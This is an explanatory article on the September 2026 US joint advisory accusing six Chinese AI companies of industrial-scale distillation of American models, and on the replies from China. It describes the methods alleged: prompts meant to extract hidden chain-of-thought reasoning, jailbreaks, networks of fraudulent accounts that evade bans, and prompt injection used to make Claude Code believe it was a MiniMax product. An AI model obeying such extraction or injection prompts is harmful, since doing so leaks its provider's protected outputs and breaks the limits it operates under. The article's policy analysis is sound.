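# Reactions to and consequences of the September 2026 US advisory on Chinese AI distillation

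## Distillation and the accusations made before September 2026

On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a joint cybersecurity advisory about six Chinese AI companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu). The agencies accused the companies of training their models on very large quantities of answers taken from American models, in breach of the American companies' terms of service. In AI development, distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. The agencies use "industrial-scale distillation" to mean organised, high-volume distillation that breaks a provider's terms.

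American AI companies had been accusing Chinese developers of distilling their models since early 2025, citing larger numbers each time, and the White House repeated the accusation in April 2026.

### How distillation works

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the answers of another, usually stronger model, the teacher. The student's developer writes a large set of prompts, such as programming tasks or mathematics problems, and normally sends them through the teacher's API, the interface that lets software send requests to a model. The developer stores the exchanges, each consisting of a request and its answer, and removes duplicates and bad answers, for example by running the code or checking the result of a calculation. The student is then trained to reproduce the remaining answers. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, pointed out in *Adversarial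 Distillation* (2026) that developers can target particular skills through their choice of prompts.

How much the student learns from each answer depends on how much of the teacher's output the developer can see. A language model writes one token (roughly a short word or part of one) at a time, and before each token it computes a probability for every possible token. Suppose the teacher is finishing a sentence about gas pressure and gives "rises" a probability of 0.70, "increases" 0.25 and "falls" 0.01. A developer who has the whole list can train the student to match it. From this one position, the student learns that "increases" would have been nearly as good and "falls" would have been a mistake. If the teacher gives token *i* the probability *p*ᵢ and the student gives it *q*ᵢ, training reduces the sum −Σ *p*ᵢ log *q*ᵢ, which is smallest when the two lists agree. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol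 Vinyals and Jeff Dean of Google described this method in 2015 for image and speech recognition.

A paying customer usually gets only the text. If the teacher wrote "rises", the customer sees just that word, so the sum shrinks to a single term, −log *q* for "rises", and the information about the alternatives is lost. Recovering even some of it requires many more answers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, wrote in its *Issue Brief* (2026) that a company distilling its own model can use the probabilities and even the model's internal activations, while an outsider working without permission often has only the outputs.

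Those outputs are much more useful when they include the teacher's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before its final answer. A student can learn almost nothing from the answer "17" to a competition problem unless it also sees the working, which might run to two thousand tokens and shows how to set up the problem and where to check for errors. For this reason, the Frontier Model Forum calls chains of thought a prime target. American companies typically hide them or show customers a summary. People trying to distill the models write prompts meant to trick them into revealing the full version, or ask them to reconstruct the reasoning afterwards.

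The teacher model can also grade the student's work. In reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, the student attempts hard problems and gets a reward for each success. A sum is easy to check, but it is much harder to judge whether a program of many thousands of lines still works after its conversion to another programming language, so a developer can have a stronger model do the grading. The student then learns from the teacher's grades and may never copy a sentence of its text. CNAS counts this grading as a form of distillation, along with using the stronger model to clean training data.

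Distillation does not copy the teacher model itself, because the model's weights, the numbers set during training, stay on the provider's servers. Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, told senators on 22 April 2026 that distillation lets a developer speed up or skip some phases of training but cannot "steal" a model wholesale (Toner, 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). She thought it gave Chinese developers at least some benefit but was unlikely to be the main reason they kept close behind American ones.

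Distillation is also common. Small models are cheaper and faster to run, so laboratories routinely distil their own large ones. Google makes its Gemini Flash models this way, Toner noted. Academics distil commercial models for research without much objection, and OpenAI offers its business customers tools for distillation. The American complaint is therefore about distilling without permission. The companies' terms forbid customers to use outputs to build competing models, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, does not sell access in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad.

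Requests from China still reach Claude through resellers and proxies, known in the trade as transfer stations. CNAS found that the busiest reseller of Claude access on Chinese shopping platforms had completed more than 50,000 transactions. Most requests sent through such a service may have nothing to do with distillation, since its customers include programmers who want help with code and people who need a translation. This mix of requests helps hide distillation and makes it harder for the American provider to tell who sent a given request.

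### The disclosures of February 2026

Suspicion of distillation came before any public evidence. In late 2024, Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI's Latest Rivals Are Getting Help From… OpenAI* that researchers at OpenAI believed some rivals were training on the chains of thought of o1, its first reasoning model. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model whose low reported training cost unsettled stock markets. OpenAI and Microsoft soon claimed that DeepSeek had trained R1 partly on ChatGPT's outputs, according to *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026) by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute.

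On 12 February 2026, OpenAI sent a memo to the House of Representatives' select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. It accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories, according to a Bloomberg report carried by the Taipei Times (2026). OpenAI said it had observed accounts linked to DeepSeek employees developing ways around its access restrictions, including third-party routers that masked where requests came from. It also said DeepSeek employees had written code to automatically collect outputs for distillation. DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, did not immediately answer Reuters' requests for comment, The News reported.

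Google published its own findings the same day. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini write out its full reasoning instead of the summary it normally shows. One prompt told the model that the language of its "thinking content" must match the user's. Google inferred from the breadth of the questions that someone wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. It said its systems had recognised the attempt in real time and protected the reasoning traces. Google blamed the distillation on researchers and private companies around the world, but named no company or country. People in Washington later tended to forget that Google had not named a country. Toner's testimony, for example, grouped Google with OpenAI and Anthropic as having detected distillation by Chinese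 firms.

The most detailed accusation came on 23 February. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had together generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It called the campaigns "industrial-scale", a term the White House used in April and the three agencies used in September.

| Company | Exchanges alleged | What the prompts sought | Grounds Anthropic gave for naming the company |
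|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning; marking of answers; harmless rewrites of politically sensitive questions | request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | reasoning and tool use by AI agents; coding; data analysis; computer vision | request metadata that matched public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding by AI agents; tool use | metadata and infrastructure; timing that fitted its public product plans |

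Anthropic said that DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. This would produce chain-of-thought training data in bulk even though the real chain of thought stayed hidden. Anthropic caught the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. It said that when it released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The accounts belonged to what Anthropic called "hydra clusters", networks in which a new account replaces each one the company bans. One such network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

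Anthropic said it had "high confidence" in all three attributions, and that in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Its post described the indicators but did not include the underlying records, so readers outside the company could not verify the attributions from it. None of the three accused companies had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations.

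Of the three companies, DeepSeek dominated headlines and congressional hearings but accounted for only about one per cent of the exchanges, while MiniMax accounted for about four fifths. This affects how much training material each could have gained. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, estimated that the 16 million exchanges came to between 150 billion and 400 billion tokens. CNAS argued that even a third of that total would be vastly larger than the 6.4 billion tokens that the research group Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek used for R1's supervised fine-tuning, the stage at which a model imitates worked solutions. But the exchanges were not split evenly. Lambert's range implies roughly 9,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. At that rate, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges come to between 1.4 billion and 3.8 billion tokens, less than Epoch AI's estimate for R1, and MiniMax's share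 would be well over 100 billion. These figures measure traffic, and nobody outside the companies knows how much of it was used in training.

CNAS reasonably replies that the disclosed campaigns are only the ones that someone detected, and that a small set of well-chosen reasoning examples can be more useful than its size suggests. The reported figures are therefore a poor guide to whether the real effect is large or small.

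### The White House memorandum and the State Department cable

The administration responded to the companies on 23 April 2026 with National Security and Technology Memorandum 4 (NSTM-4). Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model 'Exploitation' by Chinese Rivals* (2026) described the measures as the first major US response to Silicon Valley's complaints. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, signed the memorandum and addressed it to the heads of government departments and agencies. He wrote that the government had information about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distill US frontier AI systems" by foreign entities, principally based in China. (Frontier systems, or frontier models, are the most capable of their time.) He wrote that the campaigns used tens of thousands of proxy accounts to escape detection and exposed proprietary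 information with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. According to Asia Times, he also acknowledged that distilled models do not match the full performance of the originals.

Kratsios made four commitments:

- to share information with American AI companies about foreign attempts at distillation, including the tactics and the actors involved;
- to help the companies coordinate their defences with one another;
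- to work with industry on best practices for detecting and stopping the campaigns;
- to "explore a range of measures" for holding foreign actors accountable.

The commitment on coordination addressed companies' uncertainty about antitrust law, which competitors risk breaking when they exchange information. In Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, a lawyer at the Law Reform Institute explained that companies were sharing little about distillation because they were unsure what the law allowed. He asked the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission for guidance like their 2014 statement that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information should not raise antitrust concerns.

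Kratsios had promised only to look for accountability measures. In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) thought the whole list resembled the ineffective steps Washington had taken during twenty years of Chinese intellectual property theft. He regretted that it left out controls on chip exports, which he considered the strongest tool available, and suspected this was because President Trump was due to meet President Xi Jinping in mid-May. In *AI Distillation Attacks*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, also asked for specific accountability mechanisms. The Just Security article was less critical, arguing that although the memorandum imposed no penalties on anyone, a credible threat held in reserve gives a government something to bargain with.

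A day later, in a cable dated 24 April, the State Department instructed diplomats around the world to raise "concerns over adversaries' extraction and distillation of U.S. A.I. models" with their host governments, according to a Reuters report by Satter. The department sent a separate démarche, a formal diplomatic protest, to Beijing. The cable mentioned DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, the three companies Anthropic had accused in February.

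Its stated purpose was for diplomats to "warn of the risks of utilizing AI models distilled from US proprietary AI models" and prepare the ground for possible follow-up, according to *US orders global diplomatic push over alleged Chinese AI distillation* (2026). Washington was therefore advising other countries against using the Chinese models, as well as complaining about distillation. DeepSeek had just unveiled its latest model, V4. The Chinese embassy in Washington had already dismissed the White House's accusations as "baseless allegations" and said that Beijing attached great importance to protecting intellectual property, in a statement quoted in The Nightly's *US issues global warning over allegations China is stealing intellectual property*.

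### The letter about Alibaba, and the summer

According to Anthropic, the warnings did not stop "the largest known distillation attack on Anthropic to date", a phrase quoted by Quartz (2026). On 10 June the company wrote to Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the chair and the senior Democrat of the Senate Banking Committee, accusing operators affiliated with Alibaba and its AI laboratory, Qwen. Anthropic alleged in the letter, which Reuters saw and The Standard reported on, that the operators had used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June. That averages about 640,000 exchanges a day over 45 days, and the total is well above that of the three February campaigns combined.

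According to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*, the letter dated the campaign after the Kratsios memorandum, which would make it an act of defiance. By the dates Reuters gave, the campaign began the day before the memorandum, so the memorandum cannot have provoked it. The discrepancy is otherwise small, because nearly all of the campaign still took place after the memorandum.

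Unlike DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, which are young AI firms, Alibaba is one of China's largest technology groups, and its shares trade in New York. They fell by more than three per cent on news of the accusation, and Alibaba had no comment. The company was already suing the Defense Department for adding it on 8 June to the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, a label it called baseless.

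Anthropic had its own interests in the matter. It had filed confidentially to go public, and cheap imitations of Claude were a risk to its business. It was also in dispute with the administration over restrictions the Commerce Department placed on its newest models two days after the date of the letter. Anthropic asked Washington to clarify the antitrust rules and penalise companies that distil American models, and repeated its support for chip export controls.

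Export controls did not suit the request for penalties, because they govern goods, software and technology that leave the country, and a customer who sends a prompt to Claude receives only an answer. "Querying it through an API is not exporting the model," Kevin Wolf, a former assistant secretary of commerce for export administration, told Osmonbekov (2026) in *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*. The Commerce Department could still put a company on a trade blacklist, but it had held off blacklisting DeepSeek to avoid raising tensions with Beijing.

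In July the US government made more direct threats, raising the possibility of investigations and sanctions over Moonshot's new model Kimi K3. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusation in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. Almost all the public evidence still came from the companies that said they were victims. Kratsios had referred to government information without publishing it, and the State Department's cable was an internal instruction that reporters had seen. By the end of August no US intelligence or law-enforcement agency had issued a public finding that named the companies responsible, and the government had penalised nobody for distillation.

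## What the advisory of 8 September 2026 alleged and recommended

Until September 2026, the public accusations had come from American AI companies and a few White House officials. That month, the NSA, the FBI and the civilian cyber defence agency CISA jointly made the accusation in advisory AA26-251A, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). Before this advisory on breaches of the AI companies' terms of service, the same agencies had issued joint warnings about Russian state hackers and the BlackMatter ransomware, as Edwards (2026) noted in *NSA, FBI & CISA Issue Advisory on China-Based AI Distillation Campaigns*.

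### The central claim

The agencies accept that distillation is a "legitimate and useful technique in AI research". They object to what they call "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" distillation on an industrial scale. They allege that, from late 2024 or earlier, the six companies took "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests" from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and xAI's Grok. They say this let the companies build frontier models much faster and more cheaply, but their summary of the findings gives no figure for the savings.

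The NSA, CISA and FBI also gave distillation more importance than earlier accusers had. They wrote that the "sheer scale" and sophistication of the campaigns show distillation to be "the critical core" of the companies' model development, rather than a supplement to it. In April, Toner had told senators that distillation was unlikely to be the main reason Chinese developers kept close behind.

That conclusion doesn't follow from scale alone. The number of requests shows how hard a company worked to collect American outputs. Determining how much of a model's ability came from those outputs would require knowing what went into its training and how well it performs without them. The quantities are also imprecise. Lambert had estimated that the three campaigns Anthropic disclosed in February involved 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, so "billions" for six companies over nearly two years can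 only be a lower bound.

The agencies wrote that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) pointed out that the agencies inferred this awareness and presented no direct evidence of state direction or coordination. Some of the coverage went further than awareness. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* described the practice as "tacitly encouraged but not directed" by leaders in Beijing.

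### The charges against each company

The agencies gave DeepSeek and Moonshot the most space, with a list of American models for each, and covered the other four companies in a few sentences each. The table sets out the agencies' allegations, along with SecureWorld's account of the skills Z.AI sought. "Agentic" skills are those a model needs to carry out multi-step tasks with software tools.

| Company | Period alleged | US models named | Skills sought, and Chinese models said to have benefited |
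|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | from late 2024 at the latest; the list of models covers late 2024 to mid-2025 | Claude 3.7, Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1; Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews; GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4 Mini, GPT-4 Nano, GPT-5; Grok 4 | reasoning, legal work, agentic functions, question answering, several kinds of writing; R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot AI | from mid-2025 at the latest | Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 Thinking, Fable 5; GPT-3, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-5, GPT-5 Codex, GPT-5 Pro, GPT-oss-20b; Gemini 2.5 Pro, Flash and Flash-Image; Nano Banana; Grok Code Fast-1 | software engineering, mathematics, supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning; Kimi K2 and Kimi K3 |
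| Alibaba | late 2025 | "Claude-4", Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet; GPT-5 | software engineering, customer-service dialogue, creation of images and characters, combining training methods; Qwen |
| MiniMax | late 2025 | Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus; Gemini 1, 2.5 Pro and 3 Pro | chain-of-thought reasoning, software engineering, supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning; M2 |
| StepFun | late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1 and 4.5; GPT-5.2, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.1 Codex, GPT-5 Pro and Mini | coding and agentic functions; Step 4 |
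| Z.AI | by mid-2026 | GPT-5.5; Claude Opus 4.8 | chain-of-thought reasoning |

Stan (2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, called the statement about DeepSeek's costs the sharpest line. DeepSeek's technical report on V3 gave a training cost of $5.6 million, which helped persuade markets that a frontier model could be cheap to build. The agencies call the figure "misleading" because it leaves out "the true cost of the data acquired through extensive malicious distillation".

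"True cost" could mean what DeepSeek paid for access to the American models, which could be added to the $5.6 million if the amount were known. It could also mean what the American companies spent on building those models, in which case the complaint is about who paid for the research. SecureWorld read it the second way, as a claim that American research had subsidised DeepSeek's efficiency without consent. The agencies gave no corrected figure, so readers can't tell from the remark what V3 actually cost.

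The agencies also listed nine capabilities that DeepSeek allegedly distilled, though some of the labels, such as "functional creation optimization", are hard to interpret without an explanation. Several of the American models on the list, including GPT-5, came out after R1, and these dates became part of the dispute over the evidence.

The agencies alleged that Moonshot had "extracted significant Claude Fable 5 data to train its Kimi-K3 model", and had used data from GPT-4o for the earlier Kimi K2. They did not say how much data they considered "significant". CyberScoop described Fable 5 as Anthropic's most advanced model on general sale at the time. Kratsios had already accused Moonshot in July of distilling Fable, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*.

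CyberScoop counted 18 American models in the Moonshot list. The true number is a little smaller, because the list includes Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image both under that name and under its popular name, Nano Banana. The list also oddly includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model that anyone may download and run. A company that runs it on its own machines has no access restrictions to evade.

The agencies alleged that MiniMax distilled Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and also used it for everyday work on its own software. Such everyday use is distillation only if the outputs are used to train a model, but it would still get around Anthropic's refusal to sell in China. The agencies also said MiniMax had tried to convince Claude Code that it was a MiniMax product. They called the method prompt injection, which means slipping instructions into the text a model reads to change its behavior.

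The advisory's allegation against Alibaba covers late 2025. Anthropic's letter to the senators had described a campaign between April and June 2026, so neither accusation confirms the other. If both are right, Alibaba continued its distillation for longer than either one suggests.

Anthropic had not accused StepFun or Z.AI in its February post or its June letter. According to CyberInsider, the agencies alleged that by mid-2026 Z.AI had taken billions of tokens of output from Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. That is the most recent activity alleged against any of the companies.

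### The alleged routes to the American models

The agencies describe companies that spread their requests over many routes so that no single American provider could see them all. Some requests went directly to the developers' APIs. Others went through cloud providers that also offer the models, or through aggregators, which give customers one connection to many models and strip out identifying information. The agencies also mention the transfer stations that CNAS described. According to SecureWorld, these stations sell access for a fraction of the official price.

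The companies also allegedly saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers. StepFun organised its access around a pool of employee accounts, according to SecureWorld.

Much of the document maps these practices to MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. The agencies also list four practices that the catalogue lacked: evading regional and subscription limits, routing all requests through one central system, automatically removing identifying data, and managing quotas and costs systematically. They argue that such practices show investment and planning, which distinguish the campaigns from opportunistic misuse. The reported volume of queries would fit that argument. The Japanese trade publication ＠IT reported that the agencies described thousands to millions of queries on a single subject over days to months (*「中国AIがClaudeやGPTから数十億トークン抽出」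 米当局が暴いた「知識蒸留」の実態*, 2026).

Any large business buying from several AI providers at once would also want central routing and cost control, so these features suggest only that the customer is organised. The argument that the customer is malicious depends on the rest of the pattern, especially the disguised origin of the requests and the attempts to extract hidden reasoning.

### What the agencies published as evidence

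Lyngaas wrote in CNN's report, *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out 'industrial-scale' theft*, that the advisory "puts more evidence behind those accusations". The advisory does contain more detail than any earlier government statement. For example, it specifies which versions of Claude StepFun allegedly used and roughly when, which is specific enough to be challenged. But the agencies included no request logs, account records or samples of the training data, and did not explain how they had traced the traffic to each company. The only footnote to the charges against DeepSeek and Moonshot cites DeepSeek's report on V3 as the source of the $5.6 million figure and provides no evidence of distillation.

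Some of the advisory's claims match what Anthropic published in February, including those about DeepSeek's requests for step-by-step reasoning and MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model within 24 hours. *US Agencies Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Extracting Advanced AI Models* (Paganini, 2026) attributes the switch to Moonshot, but SecureWorld and CyberInsider attribute it to MiniMax. According to SecureWorld, the agencies also cited industry disclosures for the networks of tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts. The agencies may have checked these claims against their own information, but without knowing whether they did, readers should not count Anthropic's post and the advisory as two independent sources.

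Other details are harder to explain from American records alone. The agencies describe how the Chinese companies checked the quality of the answers they had collected and chose the cheapest route for a request. Both would happen largely on the Chinese side, where Anthropic or OpenAI could see little of them. The agencies may have learned these details through intelligence collection, which they would have good reason to protect, or inferred them from patterns in the traffic. The two sources would deserve very different degrees of confidence, and readers cannot tell from the charges which one the agencies used.

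### The three recommendations

The agencies asked American AI companies to take three "immediate actions": detect distillation, alter their answers to suspected distillers, and share intelligence with one another.

To detect distillation, the NSA, CISA and FBI suggest starting with unusual use. They recommend comparing each account's payments with its usage, and looking for new accounts that go straight to their maximum usage or individual subscriptions with the traffic of a whole company. Paganini listed further signs from the advisory, including accounts that run day and night without the pauses a human user would take and shared accounts that log in from many addresses. Each sign has innocent explanations, and a business with hundreds of programmers and automated tools can produce most of them. eSecurity Planet cautioned in *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation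 Attacks* (2026) that volume alone cannot establish malice.

The second recommendation drew the most comment. The agencies suggest that a provider that recognises a distiller "subtly alter" its answers without telling the user, instead of blocking the account as it normally would. Hsiao (2026), in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers*, called this the most striking step in the document. SecureWorld listed the changes the agencies suggest: shallower reasoning, a different but still correct path to the answer, or variations in style. CyberInsider added that a provider could pass suspicious requests to a less capable model.

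A student model cannot learn what its teacher leaves out, such as half the steps of a proof. Altering answers in this way does not alert the distiller, who may go on paying for poor training data. When a provider blocks an account, the owner knows at once that the provider has noticed, and the agencies allege that the Chinese companies' systems then switch automatically to another route.

Altering answers effectively would be difficult, because the agencies allege that the companies run "sophisticated quality evaluation frameworks" to detect whether a provider has tampered with its answers. An alteration would have to be small enough to pass those checks but large enough to spoil the data. Publishing the recommendation also warned distillers to look for alterations.

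Detection errors would leave some ordinary customers with weakened answers. Suppose a provider has a million accounts, including 25,000 that belong to distillers, and its detector catches 90 per cent of the distillers but wrongly flags one per cent of everyone else. It would flag 22,500 distillers and 9,750 other customers, so about three in ten of the accounts receiving weakened answers would belong to innocent people. They would not know, so they could not complain. A stricter threshold would wrongly flag fewer customers but miss more distillers. In their short summary, the agencies refer to "suspected" attempts, whereas Hsiao and CyberInsider both described the measure as one for high-confidence cases, which would be the safer standard.

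The agencies made an exception for AI safety researchers and outside evaluators. According to SecureWorld, they said providers should inform these users of any changes. An evaluator who unknowingly tested a weakened model would publish wrong results about the real one. But a benchmark looks like distillation because both consist of many similar prompts sent by a program, so the exception works best for evaluators who identify themselves beforehand.

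The third recommendation, sharing intelligence, is a response to the alleged spreading of requests over many routes. Anthropic might see one part of a campaign, a cloud provider another and an aggregator a third, none of which looks alarming until the three are combined. The agencies want model developers, cloud platforms and aggregators to compare what they see and to cooperate with the government and allied countries. SecureWorld objected that the agencies did not say who should organise this or what legal protection the companies would have. That left in place the uncertainty about antitrust law that was already holding back such exchanges.

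### A warning without legal force

An advisory is a public warning with advice. In the official announcement, which Manufacturing Business Technology reprinted in *CISA Releases Advisory on China-Based Attacks Targeting AI Companies*, the agencies said they had issued it "to raise awareness". In a statement quoted by MeriTalk, CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, said "we strongly urge AI companies to take immediate steps". This was a request, and an American company that ignored it would have broken no rule.

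The advisory did not fine the six Chinese companies, impose trade restrictions on them or ban their products. It also did not determine whether they had broken any law. The agencies accused them of violating terms of use, which are contracts between a provider and its customers, but an advisory is not a court judgment on whether they breached those contracts.

The agencies put no limits on sharing the document, and it soon reached readers who had little use for its advice. WaterISAC (2026), the security information centre for American water utilities, told members in a notice that the measures were meant for AI developers, but suggested that utilities could ask their AI suppliers how they deal with account abuse.

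SecureWorld read the advisory as the technical companion to a policy the White House had already set. It noted that the agencies referred to the April memorandum, NSTM-4, and to National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, on the use of AI in national security. Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026) reported that a presidential memorandum of 5 June, apparently Memorandum 11, had told government agencies to work with private companies to protect advanced AI from malicious distillation.

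Penalties would have to come from other parts of the government. The Treasury can impose financial sanctions, and the Commerce Department keeps the Entity List, which names foreign parties that may not receive controlled American goods without a licence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote in a post on X, which Lyngaas quoted, that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" when Chinese companies' covert distillation amounts to intellectual property theft.

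## How the Chinese government and the named companies replied

The Chinese government replied on 9 September, a day after the US agencies published the advisory. The Foreign Ministry gave a reply of a few sentences at a regular press conference. The Commerce Ministry issued a long statement defending distillation, accusing the US government of double standards and threatening countermeasures if it acted against Chinese AI companies.

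### The two official replies

At the press conference, the news agency AFP asked Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning about the accusation that DeepSeek, Moonshot and other Chinese laboratories were stealing the capabilities of American models. Mao said she had not read the report, according to Yicai's *美国安机构指责中国企业蒸馏美国模型，中方回应* (2026) and Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026). The ministry's English transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on September 9, 2026*, omits that remark. Mao credited China's progress in AI to self-reliance in science and technology and to open cooperation. She also asked the United States to act on the "important common understandings" between the two presidents and to stop making false allegations.

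Mao was therefore calling the allegations false without having read them, and she did not mention distillation. A mild answer suited the upcoming talks between President Trump and President Xi. The talks were due later that month and were expected to cover AI governance, according to *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News.

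The Commerce Ministry was much blunter. It said the charge of industrial-scale distillation had "neither a factual nor a legal basis", according to the full statement that the newsletter Sinocism published with a translation in *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026). It called the advisory further proof that Washington wanted technological hegemony and a monopoly on computing power. The ministry offered to talk, since the two presidents had agreed to a government dialogue on AI, but said China would take "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese AI companies. The wording "resolute countermeasures" comes from *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), an English report by the state news agency Xinhua.

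That threat was more specific than the one the ministry had made in the summer. On 27 July, after American officials talked of investigations and sanctions over Moonshot's Kimi K3, the Commerce Ministry (MOFCOM) promised "all necessary measures" against any action that did substantive harm to China's interests. In September it said it would retaliate against suppression of Chinese AI companies, but did not say how.

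The ministry did not treat the advisory as such an action. Its warning applied better to the sanctions and Entity List designations that Bessent had said would be options. Before the advisory, in another dispute, the ministry and other departments had announced countermeasures against a series of restrictions that the US Federal Communications Commission and the Department of Homeland Security had already introduced.

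### The double-standard argument

The Commerce Ministry said that distillation is a neutral technique that developers worldwide use, and that American companies use it on Chinese models. It accused Washington of applying a double standard by condemning only Chinese companies, in order to protect an American monopoly.

Both governments accept that distillation is legitimate, and the US agencies had also called it useful. The agencies object to the scale of the Chinese companies' distillation and to the way the companies allegedly got access, through resellers, shared subscriptions and disguised requests. The ministry did not discuss any of those practices. The agencies can object to them without contradicting their view that distillation is legitimate in general. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), a Global Times report, instead presented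 that view as a weakness in the American case, since the agencies went on to accuse Chinese companies of misconduct for distilling.

The ministry also argued for widespread distillation, saying that the technique makes learning more efficient and helps developing countries and ordinary people share in the benefits of AI. Cheaper models probably help poorer users. That is a reason for American companies to permit more distillation, or for governments to require them to, but it is irrelevant to whether the six companies had permission.

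The ministry's denial is also unclear. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States*, a translation of the July statement, includes a note that the ministry flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models but argued that distillation was widespread in both countries. The September statement has the same two parts. These are compatible, because someone can deny an act and add that it would have been harmless. But the ministry did not say whether "no factual basis" meant that the companies never trained on Claude's answers, that they did so on a smaller scale than the agencies alleged, or only that the agencies had not proved it.

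In July the ministry had made an argument about the facts that it left out of its September statement. It complained that Washington was ignoring how close together Chinese and American models came out, and that some Chinese models already led in certain capabilities, such as front-end coding (writing the parts of a website that users see). Presumably it meant that a company cannot copy a model that has only just appeared, or overtake a model it is copying. Neither point is conclusive. MiniMax had allegedly turned to a new Claude model within a day of its release, and a company can also train on older American models while it waits for the next one. A model trained on the outputs of several others, with additional training of its own, can do better than each of them at some tasks.

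The ministry's second premise was that American companies' own research reports disclosed extensive distillation of Chinese models. (In Xinhua's English version, the companies had distilled "a large number of Chinese models", a somewhat different claim.) The ministry named no company, but the premise is true of at least one very large one. According to a Chinese commentary, Huxiu's *美国三大安全机构，盯上中国AI蒸馏* (2026), the American AI chip maker Nvidia has openly trained its own models on data generated by Alibaba's Qwen3 and by DeepSeek-R1, and has called R1 a "teacher model".

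However, Nvidia had permission to use DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models this way. DeepSeek released R1's weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and resell the material, and explicitly said that users could distil R1 to train other models. Alibaba released Qwen3 under the similarly permissive Apache licence. Nvidia could download both models, run them on its own machines and train on their answers without opening an account with either company. The six companies allegedly used the same technique on Claude, but Anthropic's terms forbid it. To show a double standard, the ministry would need an example of Washington not objecting when an American company distilled a Chinese model against its owner's terms, but it gave none.

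In July the ministry had also cited American companies in support of its position, pointing to nearly 200 startups that had urged Washington not to cut off their access to Chinese open models, and to large multinationals that called distillation a widely used technique. The startups were defending their own use of models that Chinese companies give away, and their appeal is not evidence of how those companies trained them. As for the multinationals, the same Huxiu commentary describes an open letter in which Microsoft, Nvidia and others asked the government not to confuse legitimate distillation with misappropriation. The signatories were making much the same distinction as the three agencies, although they may well have disagreed with the agencies about which practices count as misappropriation.

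Another commentary, Huxiu's *中国大模型创始人在政治上很愚蠢* (2026), accused Anthropic in particular of hypocrisy. It pointed out that Anthropic had paid $1.5 billion in 2025 to settle a case over copyrighted books it had downloaded illegally. This is a fairer comparison than Nvidia, because both complaints are about how a company obtained its training material. The settlement damages Anthropic's standing to complain, but it doesn't show that the complaint is false. The commentary also mentioned a screenshot in which Claude identified itself as Alibaba's Qwen. That is weak evidence of distillation, since a model can pick up such sentences from ordinary web pages.

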